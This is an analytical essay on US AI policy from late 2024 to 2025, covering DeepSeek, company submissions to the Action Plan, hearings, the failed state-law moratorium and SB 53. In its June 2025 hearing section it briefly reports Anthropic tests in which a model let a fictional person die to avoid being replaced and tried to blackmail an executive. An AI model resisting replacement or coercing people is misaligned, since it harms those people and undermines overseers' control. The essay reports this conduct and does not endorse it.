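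The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to guard against the use of frontier models in biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. Developers would have had to build in safeguards against these dangers and secure their models, and the office would have reviewed models before release. Large data centers and cloud providers would have had to verify their customers' identities. These requirements follow from the argument from security. A hostile state or a terrorist group could exploit an unsafe American model, so the sponsors believed that a country that wants to stay dominant had to check its own products.

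The sponsors may have chosen the title partly for its political appeal. Romney, Reed, Moran and King had set out a similar plan in April 2024 as a framework for mitigating "extreme AI risks". Trump then won the November election on a platform that promised to repeal Biden's order on the grounds that it hindered innovation. A Republican senator seeking votes in the next Congress had good reason to describe safety review as a way of staying ahead, whatever his own reasons for supporting it.

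The bill never got a vote. The session ended on January 3, 2025, about two weeks after the sponsors introduced it, and Romney retired from the Senate the same day.

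## January to April 2025: a new president, DeepSeek and the companies' submissions

Donald Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. On the same day DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that few Americans had heard of, released a model called R1 that came close to the best American ones. The timing was a coincidence, since Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign. But within weeks politicians and companies were using both events to argue that American developers should be kept free of rules because their lead over China was narrow.

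### An order about dominance

The revocation was a single line in Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's policies. Three days later Trump signed Order 14179, published as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that the country had to develop AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and that he was "clearing a path for the United States to act decisively" to keep its global leadership. The order's one-sentence policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

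Trump told his advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any action that might stand in the way of American dominance in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and grant every available exemption until they finished. The budget office had 60 days to rewrite two Biden memos on how the government uses and buys AI, and the advisers had 180 days to produce an AI Action Plan.

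Trump did not name a rival in the order, create any new safety duty or explain how Biden's order had slowed anyone down. The reporting duties in Biden's order had never blocked a release. Trump's advisers had to check whether a rule hindered dominance, but not whether repealing it would leave a danger unaddressed. A month earlier, five senators had put the word "dominance" in the title of a bill that would have required safety reviews.

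### What DeepSeek's R1 showed

R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had released the first well-known model of this kind only four months earlier. DeepSeek let anyone download R1's weights, and it had reported spending about $5.6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on. That figure left out earlier experiments, salaries and chip purchases. On January 27 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any American company had suffered, and Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

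R1 showed that a Chinese developer could get within months of the frontier using weaker chips than American companies had, but it didn't show that China had overtaken the United States. OpenAI (2025), which had an obvious reason to play R1 down, told the White House that the model was "at best on par with several US models" and mattered mostly as a gauge of the state of the competition.

R1 was weak evidence against regulation, because American developers had faced almost no binding safety rules while DeepSeek was catching up, and DeepSeek had worked under Chinese rules that require a security assessment before many chatbots reach the public. Opponents of regulation were still quick to use it. In Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025), Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the release a "Sputnik moment",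 after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. He said the country needed a national competitiveness strategy and could not have one if companies had to follow different laws in different states. Sputnik is an odd precedent for his argument, because Washington responded to it mainly by spending on a space agency, research and science education.

Supporters of export controls drew a different lesson. Anthropic (2025) wrote that the chip restrictions had worked and that the government should close the gaps in them, starting with Nvidia's H20. Nvidia introduced the H20 in 2024 for sale to China, and the existing controls did not cover it. It is worse than the H100 for the first stage of training but very good at generating text. Reinforcement learning, the technique behind reasoning models like R1, depends on this ability because the model must generate enormous numbers of attempted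 answers and learn from the successful ones.

The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, drew the opposite conclusion from R1. According to TechTarget, it believed China could innovate despite the controls, and Just Security quoted its complaint that they hurt American firms "without meaningfully slowing China's progress". R1 alone can't show whether the controls worked, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the shortage of advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money, which is some evidence that the controls were having an effect. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for the H20, and Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. The administration reversed the decision in July.

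### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy to foreign governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11. He told them that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI (Platformer, *America crafts an AI action plan*) and warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

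Vance suggested that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, officials should consider whether the rules would help the public or the company, though he did not dismiss every safety concern. People had raised the same suspicion about Altman's 2023 request for licensing.

He was much more worried about authoritarian states. He said that some of them had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their militaries, spy on people, capture foreign data and spread propaganda. Partnering with such regimes never pays off in the long term, he said, because it ties a country to a master that wants to get inside its information systems. His examples were cheap surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, which the audience would have understood as a reference to China.

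Vance did argue from security, but his concern was who sold the technology, not what it could do. On this view, a Chinese camera is dangerous because Beijing has power over the supplier. The argument doesn't cover an American model that helps a stranger build a weapon, which had worried Romney and Amodei. Vance's advice that European governments regulate less and avoid Chinese suppliers would also have helped American companies sell to them. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which China signed.

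### Five answers to the White House

On February 6 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what the Action Plan should include, with a deadline of March 15 (Federal Register, 2025). NITRD, the federal office that collected the responses, reports a total of 10,068 in *Comments Received in Response to*.

Officials had already announced that the plan would "prevent unnecessarily burdensome requirements from hindering private sector innovation". The companies therefore knew what the administration wanted, and their submissions reflect both what they wanted from it and what they thought would persuade it. Platformer noticed that the word "safety" had almost vanished from the submissions.

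OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to models whose weights they keep secret. Google explained its position in *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). Meta published the weights of its Llama models so that others could build on them. Platformer quoted Meta's submission, and PYMNTS summarized it in *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, which it calls "Little Tech". Its policy staff described the firm's requests in *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025).

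| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | Ruled by a party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and building "autocratic, authoritarian AI" | An adversary over which America must stay dominant | Named only in a passage on patents | Will set the world's AI standard if Washington restricts American open models | A foreign adversary that could take the lead if rules hold back start-ups |
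| **State laws** | Override rules on frontier model security for companies that join a voluntary federal program | No request | Override laws on frontier models | Warns that differing state rules raise costs | Washington should govern the model market; states should police harmful conduct |
| **Testing** | Voluntary | Build federal capacity now; require tests if evidence shows critical risks | Voluntary; other countries should accept a developer's home-government tests | No restrictions on open models | No rules on how developers build models |
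| **Export controls** | Strict for China, looser for most other countries | Tighter on chips, smuggling and some model weights | "Balanced", with less burden on cloud companies | None on open models | Absent from its published summary |
| **Copyright** | Protect training as fair use | No request | Protect training through fair use and similar exceptions | An executive order declaring training fair use | Clarify that existing law protects training |
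| **What the company stood to gain** | Less liability, cheaper data, more foreign customers, public support for data centers | Weaker Chinese rivals, more electricity, federal customers | Less liability, easier cloud exports, cheaper data | Freedom to keep releasing Llama, and federal agencies as users | Lower legal costs for companies it owns shares in |

The submissions differ most in how much they rely on China to make their case. OpenAI's is the most ideological. It defines "democratic AI" by a free market, freedom for developers and users, and a ban on governments using AI to control their citizens. It also says freedom needs protection from both autocratic governments and "layers of laws and bureaucracy". CNAS and SCSP had argued that democracies differ from China because they put power under law, whereas OpenAI counts laws among the threats to freedom. OpenAI did accept that developers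 should follow common-sense technical standards and "be held accountable" if they don't, which fits badly with the protection from liability it requested a few pages later.

### State laws and testing

OpenAI proposed that companies get relief from state rules in exchange for working with the Commerce Department on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". They would share what they knew about risks and let the government test models in secure facilities. The relief would apply particularly to rules on frontier model security such as SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in the states that year, most of them only proposals. It acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress.

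OpenAI's argument about China was that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. This is a fair point about a model like R1, which anyone can download and run without dealing with DeepSeek. But it is a better argument for examining foreign models, which OpenAI also proposed, than for exempting American ones from state laws. People would still face whatever risks the American models carried, and far more Americans used those models than used Chinese ones.

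Andreessen Horowitz argued on behalf of small companies. Ramaswamy and colleagues pointed out that some start-ups have no lawyer, so paperwork that Google could handle might put them out of business. They wanted the law to punish harmful uses of AI, through existing rules on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection, rather than regulate how models are built. That approach works when somebody can identify the wrongdoer and a court can compensate the victim, but much less well for the biological attack that Amodei had described to the Senate, because punishment would come too late.

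Both proposals would have replaced state safety rules with a federal system that companies could choose whether to join.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic had backed away from the mandatory tests that Altman and Amodei requested in the Senate in 2023. By March 2025 Anthropic wanted the government to first build the ability to test, then require tests if evidence showed critical national security risks. It asked Trump to preserve the AI Safety Institute, Biden's testing body, and to give testers access to classified computers.

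Anthropic used R1 as its example. R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's malicious intent was clear. But Anthropic also wrote that R1 had no direct capabilities of concern to national security, so the test mainly showed that R1 would answer such questions, not that its answers were very useful. The stronger evidence for testing concerned an American model, Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had shown "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support parts of biological weapons development, although the Chinese model was the more newsworthy example. Platformer, whose author disclosed that his partner worked at Anthropic, said the company had put AI risk in the language of national security, and compared this to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter.

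Google accepted that the government should be able to evaluate frontier models for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks, but wanted the evaluations to be voluntary. It also wanted other countries to recognize such tests, so that a developer could "test once, run everywhere". This would spare companies that sell in dozens of countries from repeated testing, and the public might lose little protection if the one test were thorough.

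Google also cited security to argue against some regulation. It opposed broad disclosure rules partly because published details could give adversaries "a roadmap" for getting around a model's protections. That worry is reasonable for public details but applies less to confidential reports to the government, which Biden had required.

### Chips, model weights and copyright

The companies disagreed most sharply over model weights. Meta wrote that export controls on open models would "take the U.S. out of that race", allowing DeepSeek to set the standard and spread authoritarian values. Anthropic recommended export restrictions on certain model weights to keep advanced models away from adversaries. Both companies assumed that America must stay ahead of China, but they disagreed about what that means. Publishing weights makes sense if the goal is for the world to build on American technology,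 but it defeats the goal of having capabilities that China lacks.

Meta's critics had evidence for their position. Platformer pointed out that researchers had already used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military, which Meta did not mention. It is also possible to restrict the most dangerous open models without restricting all of them, so the two positions were closer in practice than the rhetoric suggested. OpenAI took a position between them, saying that controls on weights, "if any", should balance protecting American models against getting other countries to use them.

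The comments on the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last week, showed the same disagreement. The rule gave close allies nearly unrestricted access to American chips, capped exports to most countries and banned exports to China and a few others.

- OpenAI wanted to keep the three groups but move many more countries into the top one and abolish the caps there. It called this "winning diffusion", and it discussed the world outside China explicitly as an addressable market.
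- Anthropic wanted the rule tightened. Buyers in the middle group could order up to 1,700 H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a license, and Anthropic thought smugglers could exploit this. It also wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with Washington before they could host more than 50,000 American chips.
- Google objected that the rule put "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", of which it is one of the largest.

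OpenAI took its argument about the contest with China furthest on copyright. American courts had not yet settled whether companies may train models on copyrighted works without permission, and the New York Times was suing OpenAI over it. OpenAI argued that Chinese developers would use the data anyway. It wrote that if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over" and democratic AI would lose.

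The first half of this is plausible, since China is unlikely to enforce American copyrights against DeepSeek. The second half assumes that a company without a fair use defense would have no data, but companies can buy licenses. OpenAI did not estimate how much that would cost or how much worse the models would be. Platformer called the idea that paying for data would mean instant defeat absurd. More than 400 Hollywood figures, including Ben Stiller and Cynthia Erivo, told the White House that AI companies should negotiate licenses as other industries do. Trump's finished plan, released in July, did not address copyright directly, but he said "China's not doing it" when he unveiled the plan, according to Ohlhausen, Ferris and colleagues in *White House Releases America’s AI Action Plan*.

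### How much of this did the contest require?

Google's submission suggests that many of the companies' requests did not depend on the contest with China. Google wrote that "we are in a global AI competition" and that America's lead was not assured, but it mentioned China itself only because Chinese holders were winning more American patents. It still asked for federal preemption, protection for training data, more electricity, lighter export rules and faster government purchasing, which were most of the requests OpenAI made.

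Companies with no stake in beating DeepSeek made several of the same requests. PYMNTS reported that Uber and JPMorgan Chase, neither of which sells a frontier model, wanted federal law to override state law. Mistral, a French developer with no American lead to defend, joined Meta in asking for open models and warned against overregulating chips.

OpenAI and Meta had also made these requests before R1 appeared, and R1 gave them a vivid example. OpenAI wrote that its proposals came from its Economic Blueprint or, in the case of copyright, updated it, and it had first published that document a week before R1. Its objection to state rules dated from the previous August, when Kwon raised it against SB 1047. Meta told the Commerce Department in March 2024 that a "restrictive approach" to sharing models could let foreign technology "become the global norm", as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says Limits on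 Sharing AI Technology May Dim US Influence* (2024) reported. That November, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI and Strengthen Global Security* (Meta, 2024) presented Llama as a way to win "the global race for AI leadership".

This means that refuting the China argument would probably not have changed what most of these companies wanted on state laws, liability or copyright. It doesn't prove that they argued in bad faith. Competition with China was real before January 2025, so an older request may have been an honest response to it, and a company can profit from a policy that is also good for the country.

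Some of the companies' requests depended on the contest with China. Export limits on Nvidia's H20 chip make little sense without a rival to deny it to, and neither do checks on foreign models for hidden back doors or protection against spies. Anthropic argued that the theft of a single frontier model could undo much of the export control regime, because the thief would gain a model trained on chips it could not buy. Anthropic stood to benefit from most of these measures, since the chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. Its call for tests that might one day bind Anthropic itself is harder to explain by commercial interest, although the company already ran such tests, so they would have cost it less than some rivals.

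Anthropic wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. It warned that developers might otherwise move to authoritarian countries with cheap electricity, where governments could seize or steal their models. The security risk is real, but a company that needs power would ask for it anyway. OpenAI suggested using the Defense Production Act to put data centers ahead of other buyers of gas turbines and transformers. Biden had used the same law to make OpenAI report its safety tests.

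Abiri, a law professor, calls this pattern the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and he quotes OpenAI and Google as examples. He thinks the belief survives because it suits companies that want freedom from regulation and politicians who want a simple story. The submissions support his account of motives better than the idea that the companies all argued the same way. Google barely used the contest with China as an argument, and Anthropic used it to ask for more oversight.

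None of the five used the argument from values to ask for binding limits on AI developers. In the wider set of comments, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, came closest to doing so. According to Just Security, the group shared the concern that Chinese open models could spread authoritarian values abroad, and it wanted an independent body to oversee how American intelligence and defense agencies use AI.

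### "We won't beat China by copying China"

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the most consistent case for light regulation when House members held a hearing on DeepSeek in April 2025. In written testimony quoted in the institute's *Congress investigates threats from China’s DeepSeek to U.S. national security*, he rejected the government's other tools as well as safety rules. He wrote that "we won't beat China by copying China", that old-fashioned trade restrictions and export controls would not "bottle up all Chinese AI advances", and that "industrial policy gimmicks" would also fail.

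He argued that America's advantage comes from leaving people free to build things, and that a government that directs investment and restricts trade gives up that advantage to imitate a rival that does both better. He wanted Congress to repeat the 1990s, when Republicans in Congress and the Clinton administration left the early internet mostly alone. His checklist included open-source tools, varied sources of energy, recruiting talented people, balancing copyright, privacy and access to data, and a national framework to override nearly 1,000 pending state and local proposals. He warned that China would win if "fear-based policies" held back American AI.

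Thierer was more consistent than the companies, several of which opposed state AI laws but wanted government help with power lines. His case against export controls is weaker than it sounds, because controls that delayed Chinese advances by only a year or two might still be worth having. His slogan also leaves unclear which American policies would count as copying China. Beijing directs capital, but it also gives its own AI companies orders that no independent court is likely to overturn. A supporter of the argument from values could therefore use the same slogan to ask for the opposite of what Thierer wanted, on the grounds that China lacks public rules and courts that can enforce them.

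## May to December 2025: hearings and the fight over state laws

In March 2025, OpenAI, Google and several other companies asked the White House for a federal law that would override state rules on AI. Republicans in Congress tried to pass one in May. The main dispute for the rest of the year was whether competition with China justified blocking state AI regulation when there was no general federal AI law.

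### Cruz's choice between America and Europe

Ted Cruz, who had chaired the first congressional hearing on AI in 2016, now ran the Senate Commerce Committee. On May 8 he called Altman, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and Brad Smith of Microsoft to testify. All four companies sell AI or the equipment behind it and would have benefited from lighter rules. Goldman (2025) described the senators as "largely friendly and deferential" in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*.

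In his opening statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Cruz connected competition with China to state laws. He said America had to beat China and could either trust entrepreneurs or adopt "the command and control policies of Europe". The American and European economies were about the same size in 1993, he said, but the American one was now more than 50 percent larger. He thought states were copying Europe's mistake, citing California's SB 1047, which he compared to a motor vehicle office for AI models. He also said the bill had been "overwhelmingly defeated", although the legislature passed it before Newsom vetoed it.

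Competition with China makes this argument urgent, but its evidence about regulation comes from Europe. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Europe also has less venture capital and a more divided market. Cruz also credited much of the American growth to shale oil and gas. China is the more relevant comparison, and it was catching up despite its own rules on chatbots.

Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, said the American lead had shrunk to about six months while states were considering burdensome laws, and asked Altman what a patchwork of them would do. Altman said it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules and that he wanted one "light touch" federal framework. Intrator worried that a company could spend heavily on a data center and then find that a new state law kept it from using the building fully.

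If the lead is only six months, a delay of a few months matters a lot, but neither Lummis nor Altman estimated how long any state law would delay a model. Altman's best example was again European. He said that OpenAI's new products reach the European Union late because a model must go through a long process before release there. This shows that rules can delay a product's release, but not that they slow development, since OpenAI had still built the models.

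The example matters more if the countries are competing for customers, as Smith believed. He expected the winner to be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts, since 78 percent of people live outside the United States and China. But he said that countries will use American AI only if they trust it, and that Washington can't influence foreign rules if it has none of its own. He pointed to privacy, where most large American companies already follow European law.

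Altman had asked senators for a licensing agency in 2023, but when Cruz asked him about a system of prior government approval, he said it would be "disastrous". Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, but that he had become "more afraid that it could go too far". Schatz replied that Americans needed to understand what they were racing for, which he thought was to make American values prevail abroad. He was making the argument from values, but he didn't say which rules it called for.

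Cruz's last question was whether the witnesses would support a "10-year learning period" in which states could not issue comprehensive AI rules, or some other form of preemption. Altman wasn't sure what a learning period meant but liked the idea of a single federal approach. Smith was the most willing, but even he wanted the federal government to take the lead on "product safety and pre-release reviews". The same day, the country's largest business lobby praised Cruz in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Sen. Cruz for Light Touch Approach to AI Regulation* and asked for a national policy in place of state rules. Companies wanted Congress to replace state laws with a federal policy, but House Republicans were about to propose blocking state rules for ten years without one.

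### The ten-year moratorium

On May 14 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a moratorium that would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. States could keep laws that treat AI like any other technology, such as ordinary fraud statutes, and laws that make AI easier to deploy. The moratorium covered both existing and future laws. It went far beyond frontier models, threatening California's rules on election deepfakes and Colorado's law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Republicans put it in the budget bill containing Trump's tax cuts because such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most others need 60 votes.

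A subcommittee discussed the idea on May 21, the day before the House passed the budget bill by a single vote. In his opening statement, the subcommittee's chairman, Florida Republican Gus Bilirakis, warned that heavy rules could kill small companies and that the country risked ceding its leadership to China, "which is close on our heels" (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership*, 2026). According to Hendrix (*US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing*, 2025), Republicans combined these warnings with attacks on Europe's AI Act, much as Cruz had.

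Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had argued against "copying China" in April, made the fullest case for the moratorium in *Adam Thierer Testimony* (2025). He counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills introduced in less than five months. He said an entrepreneur in a dorm room could face hundreds of different definitions, requirements and liability threats, which would slow growth and weaken the country's position against China. He thought consumers would still be protected because laws on unfair practices, civil rights and defective products already apply to AI. He also quoted Democrats who shared his worry about state rules. Governor Ned Lamont of Connecticut disliked the idea of "a patchwork quilt of regulations", and Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, who had signed that state's AI law, had come out in favor of a federal moratorium.

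The Democratic governors are Thierer's best evidence, since Polis had no reason to exaggerate the faults of a law he had signed. Thierer's legal precedents are weaker. In 1998 Congress barred states from putting new or discriminatory taxes on the internet but left them free to regulate fraud, privacy and much else online. In 2004 it limited federal safety rules for passengers on commercial spaceflights but still required companies to get a federal license for each launch to protect people on the ground. The AI moratorium was much broader than the tax law and had no equivalent of the launch license.

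Democrats on the subcommittee mostly ignored China. Jan Schakowsky of Illinois talked about scams and thought a moratorium should last "zero time". Kathy Castor of Florida, quoted by News From The States, brought up a 14-year-old from her state who took his own life after forming a close relationship with a chatbot. She asked why Congress wanted to "take the cops off the beat". According to the R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation*, the Democrats' witness, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, believed that states were the only defense against abuses while Congress did nothing.

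Lori Trahan of Massachusetts conceded that a patchwork of state laws is bad for business and consumers, but objected that banning such laws would take away a reason for Congress to act. She reminded Republicans that their own leaders had killed a bipartisan privacy bill once large technology companies began lobbying against it. This is a strong objection to a moratorium without a federal standard, because companies freed from state rules for ten years would have little reason to help Congress write national ones.

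The China argument also doesn't justify blocking most of the laws that the moratorium would have covered. A rule about what a chatbot may say to a child imposes some costs on its maker but has little effect on how fast the company can train its next frontier model. The sponsors needed a separate argument about start-ups and compliance costs. Thierer made one, and its merits don't depend on competition with China.

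### Safety and speed

On June 25, while the moratorium was still before the Senate, the House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with China, held its own hearing on AI. Its chair, the Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, called the competition a new Cold War. But the hearing's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), is one of the more skeptical discussions of the race that year.

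Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that "safety and speed are conflicting values" and asked how much getting safety right would reduce the chance of winning.

Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, answered that people buy cars partly because they have airbags and seat belts, and that American AI companies could likewise win customers by making reliable products. "So far, we do not see there being a tradeoff here," he said. This is also Anthropic's sales pitch, since it sells to businesses and advertises its safety work. The comparison works for faults that hurt the buyer, because drivers will pay for a seat belt, but it works less well for harm to other people. Drivers had much less interest in paying to clean up their exhaust, and governments had to require it. A model that helps a customer build a weapon is more like the exhaust. Clark allowed for this in his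 recommendations, which included more government funding for testing.

Johnson wanted to believe him but also asked Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down. "Absolutely," Mahnken said. He worried more that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over everything that might go wrong, and he suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation. Johnson had asked about "too great a degree" of safety, which was easy to agree with, and neither man said how much would be too much. Mahnken was partly wrong about China, given the security assessments in its 2017 plan. Clark said that DeepSeek tested its models for agreement with party doctrine and did no other safety work.

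Mahnken did not oppose all regulation. When asked earlier which strategic mistakes Congress might make, he first named letting "the free market rule", because China takes advantage of open markets, and then named overregulation.

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, cited China for the opposite purpose. He showed a film clip, which he introduced as a scene from *The Matrix*, of people fighting an army of machines that had escaped human control. He said that China was making an all-out push for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities and can act without people, and that such a system would "seek to surveil and suppress us at every turn". Whether AI was American or Chinese, he said, "it should not be released until we know it is safe". He said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require such systems to follow human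 values and laws.

Krishnamoorthi treated two dangers as one. The first is a Chinese government using obedient AI for surveillance. The second is AI that obeys nobody, which could arise in California as easily as in Hangzhou. His evidence for the second danger came from an American company. Clark confirmed to him that a model in an Anthropic experiment had let a fictional person die to avoid being replaced, but stressed that the researchers had made the circumstances extreme. Clark had also described a test in which Claude tried to blackmail an executive, and said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly. "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China," Clark told the committee. That is a reason to study Chinese models closely, but it assumes that someone in the United States is managing the risk.

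Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who lobbied for the AI Policy Network, distinguished between two races. One was a commercial and military race with China, which he said America should win partly through deregulation. The other was a race to superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". He wanted Congress to set up a classified program to test whether AI systems could escape human control or be used as weapons. If uncontrollable systems seemed close, he would also consider a narrow dialogue with Beijing.

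When Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked about the moratorium, no witness endorsed it. Mahnken wanted to know the details. Beall said that thousands of state bills would slow the country down but that the public wanted guardrails, so he preferred federal rules with preemption. He warned that a serious accident could bring an overreaction like the one that held back nuclear power. Clark also wanted a federal framework, and said that until one existed the country should "retain optionality to do something at the State level". Anthropic expected very powerful systems by the end of 2026, he said, so ten years was a long time to wait.

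Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, raised a different objection to using China to defend the budget bill. He said the bill would repeal most tax credits for clean energy when the AI industry needed all the electricity it could get. By his figures, China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, against about 50 in the United States. Torres opposed the bill for other reasons too, but he had a point, because Republicans defended the moratorium as necessary to beat China while other parts of the same bill worsened a known bottleneck in electricity supply.

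### Why the Senate voted 99 to 1

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Provisions in a budget bill have to affect the budget, so Cruz had earlier turned the ban into a condition on federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Opponents feared that states could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband program for enforcing a law on deepfakes, for example.

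The opposition came from both parties. Forty state attorneys general had signed a letter against the moratorium in May, and 17 Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders in late June. Many of them objected to Washington canceling laws that their own legislatures had passed. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted that she had voted for the House bill without knowing that the moratorium was in it. She said nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. Amodei also opposed the moratorium in the New York Times, although he sympathized with the worry about competing with China. He called ten years "far too blunt an instrument" and proposed a federal disclosure rule instead.

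Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, decided the outcome. Her state had passed a law protecting musicians against AI imitations of their voices, and she had worked for years on children's online safety. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt laws on both subjects, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child-safety groups and others objected that this condition could nullify the exemptions. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and proposed removing the whole provision, saying that Congress should not block the states before it had passed its own protections.

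Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the lopsided vote suggests. After the deal collapsed, Cruz himself voted for removal, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it. Republicans were hurrying to pass the tax bill by July 4 and had little reason to defend a provision that was already lost. Still, if a majority had thought the moratorium essential to beating China, Cruz would not have needed the deal. Most of the Republicans who opposed him were as worried about China as he was, but they put protecting children, musicians and their states' powers first.

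### The Action Plan on red tape and testing

Three weeks later, on July 23, the White House released *Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered in January. The Space Foundation's *AI've Got a Plan* (2025) described the plan as emphasizing faster development and deployment to keep America's advantage over China.

The passage on red tape revived the moratorium in a milder form. The administration wrote that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", and included state bureaucracy in that warning. Agencies with discretionary AI funding were to consider a state's regulations and limit funding where those rules might make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to examine whether state AI laws interfered with its work. The administration also promised not to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive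 to innovation", but did not say how officials would decide which laws qualified.

The plan's passages on testing were friendlier to safety than its title suggests. The administration accepted that the most powerful systems might soon help with cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that even their developers poorly understood how they work. It wanted the government and the companies to evaluate frontier models for these dangers together, and gave the work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the Commerce Department had renamed Biden's AI Safety Institute in June. The plan also called for research on controlling AI systems and stricter screening of customers who order synthetic DNA.

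The administration had revoked Biden's order, but it kept the testing body and much of the order's list of dangers, and added competition with China as a reason for testing. Under the plan, CAISI would also test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party positions. In September it reported that AI agents built on one of DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than the American models it had tested. American companies could still refuse to have their own models tested, and the plan gave CAISI no power to delay a release.

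Cruz returned to the subject in September with the SANDBOX Act, which would let companies apply for temporary waivers from rules that hindered testing and deploying AI. Bloomberg Government's *Key GOP Senator Opens AI Regulation Debate Urging a Light Touch* (2025) described the bill as part of a plan to outperform China through minimal regulation, and reported that Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft had embraced that approach. In an op-ed, *Will AI's Future be American?*, Cruz argued that America had to win so that AI would carry western values rather than authoritarian ones. Kratsios had made the same argument in 2020, with the same weak link between light regulation at home and values abroad.

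The bill didn't settle the question of state laws either. It dealt with outdated federal regulations, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*. Kratsios, now the president's science adviser, told senators the same day that the administration did not believe in "allowing this patchwork to go forward", according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). He argued that differing state laws give more power to large companies, which can afford to comply. Cruz did not say what a federal standard would contain.

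### What legislators passed and proposed instead

While Congress argued, California and New York passed laws for developers of frontier AI models, and Senators Hawley and Blumenthal again proposed that the federal government screen AI systems before release.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status at the end of 2025** | Signed September 29; in force from January 2026 | Signed in late December, with changes for lawmakers to adopt in 2026; in force from 2027 | Introduced September 29; no vote |
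| **Who has the main duties** | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations | Much the same companies, after the changes | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| **Main duties** | Publish a safety plan and a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Publish a safety plan; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Hand over models and information for government testing before release |
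| **Can it stop a release?** | No | No, after the changes | Yes, if the developer does not take part |
| **Penalty** | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | At least $1 million a day |

Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, and he followed the advice of an expert group Newsom had appointed. He dropped the earlier bill's mandatory shutdown ability, yearly audits and special liability, and kept disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The leading companies already published most of what SB 53 requires. The law mainly prevents them from quietly stopping, and it lets the state punish a company that breaks its own safety plan.

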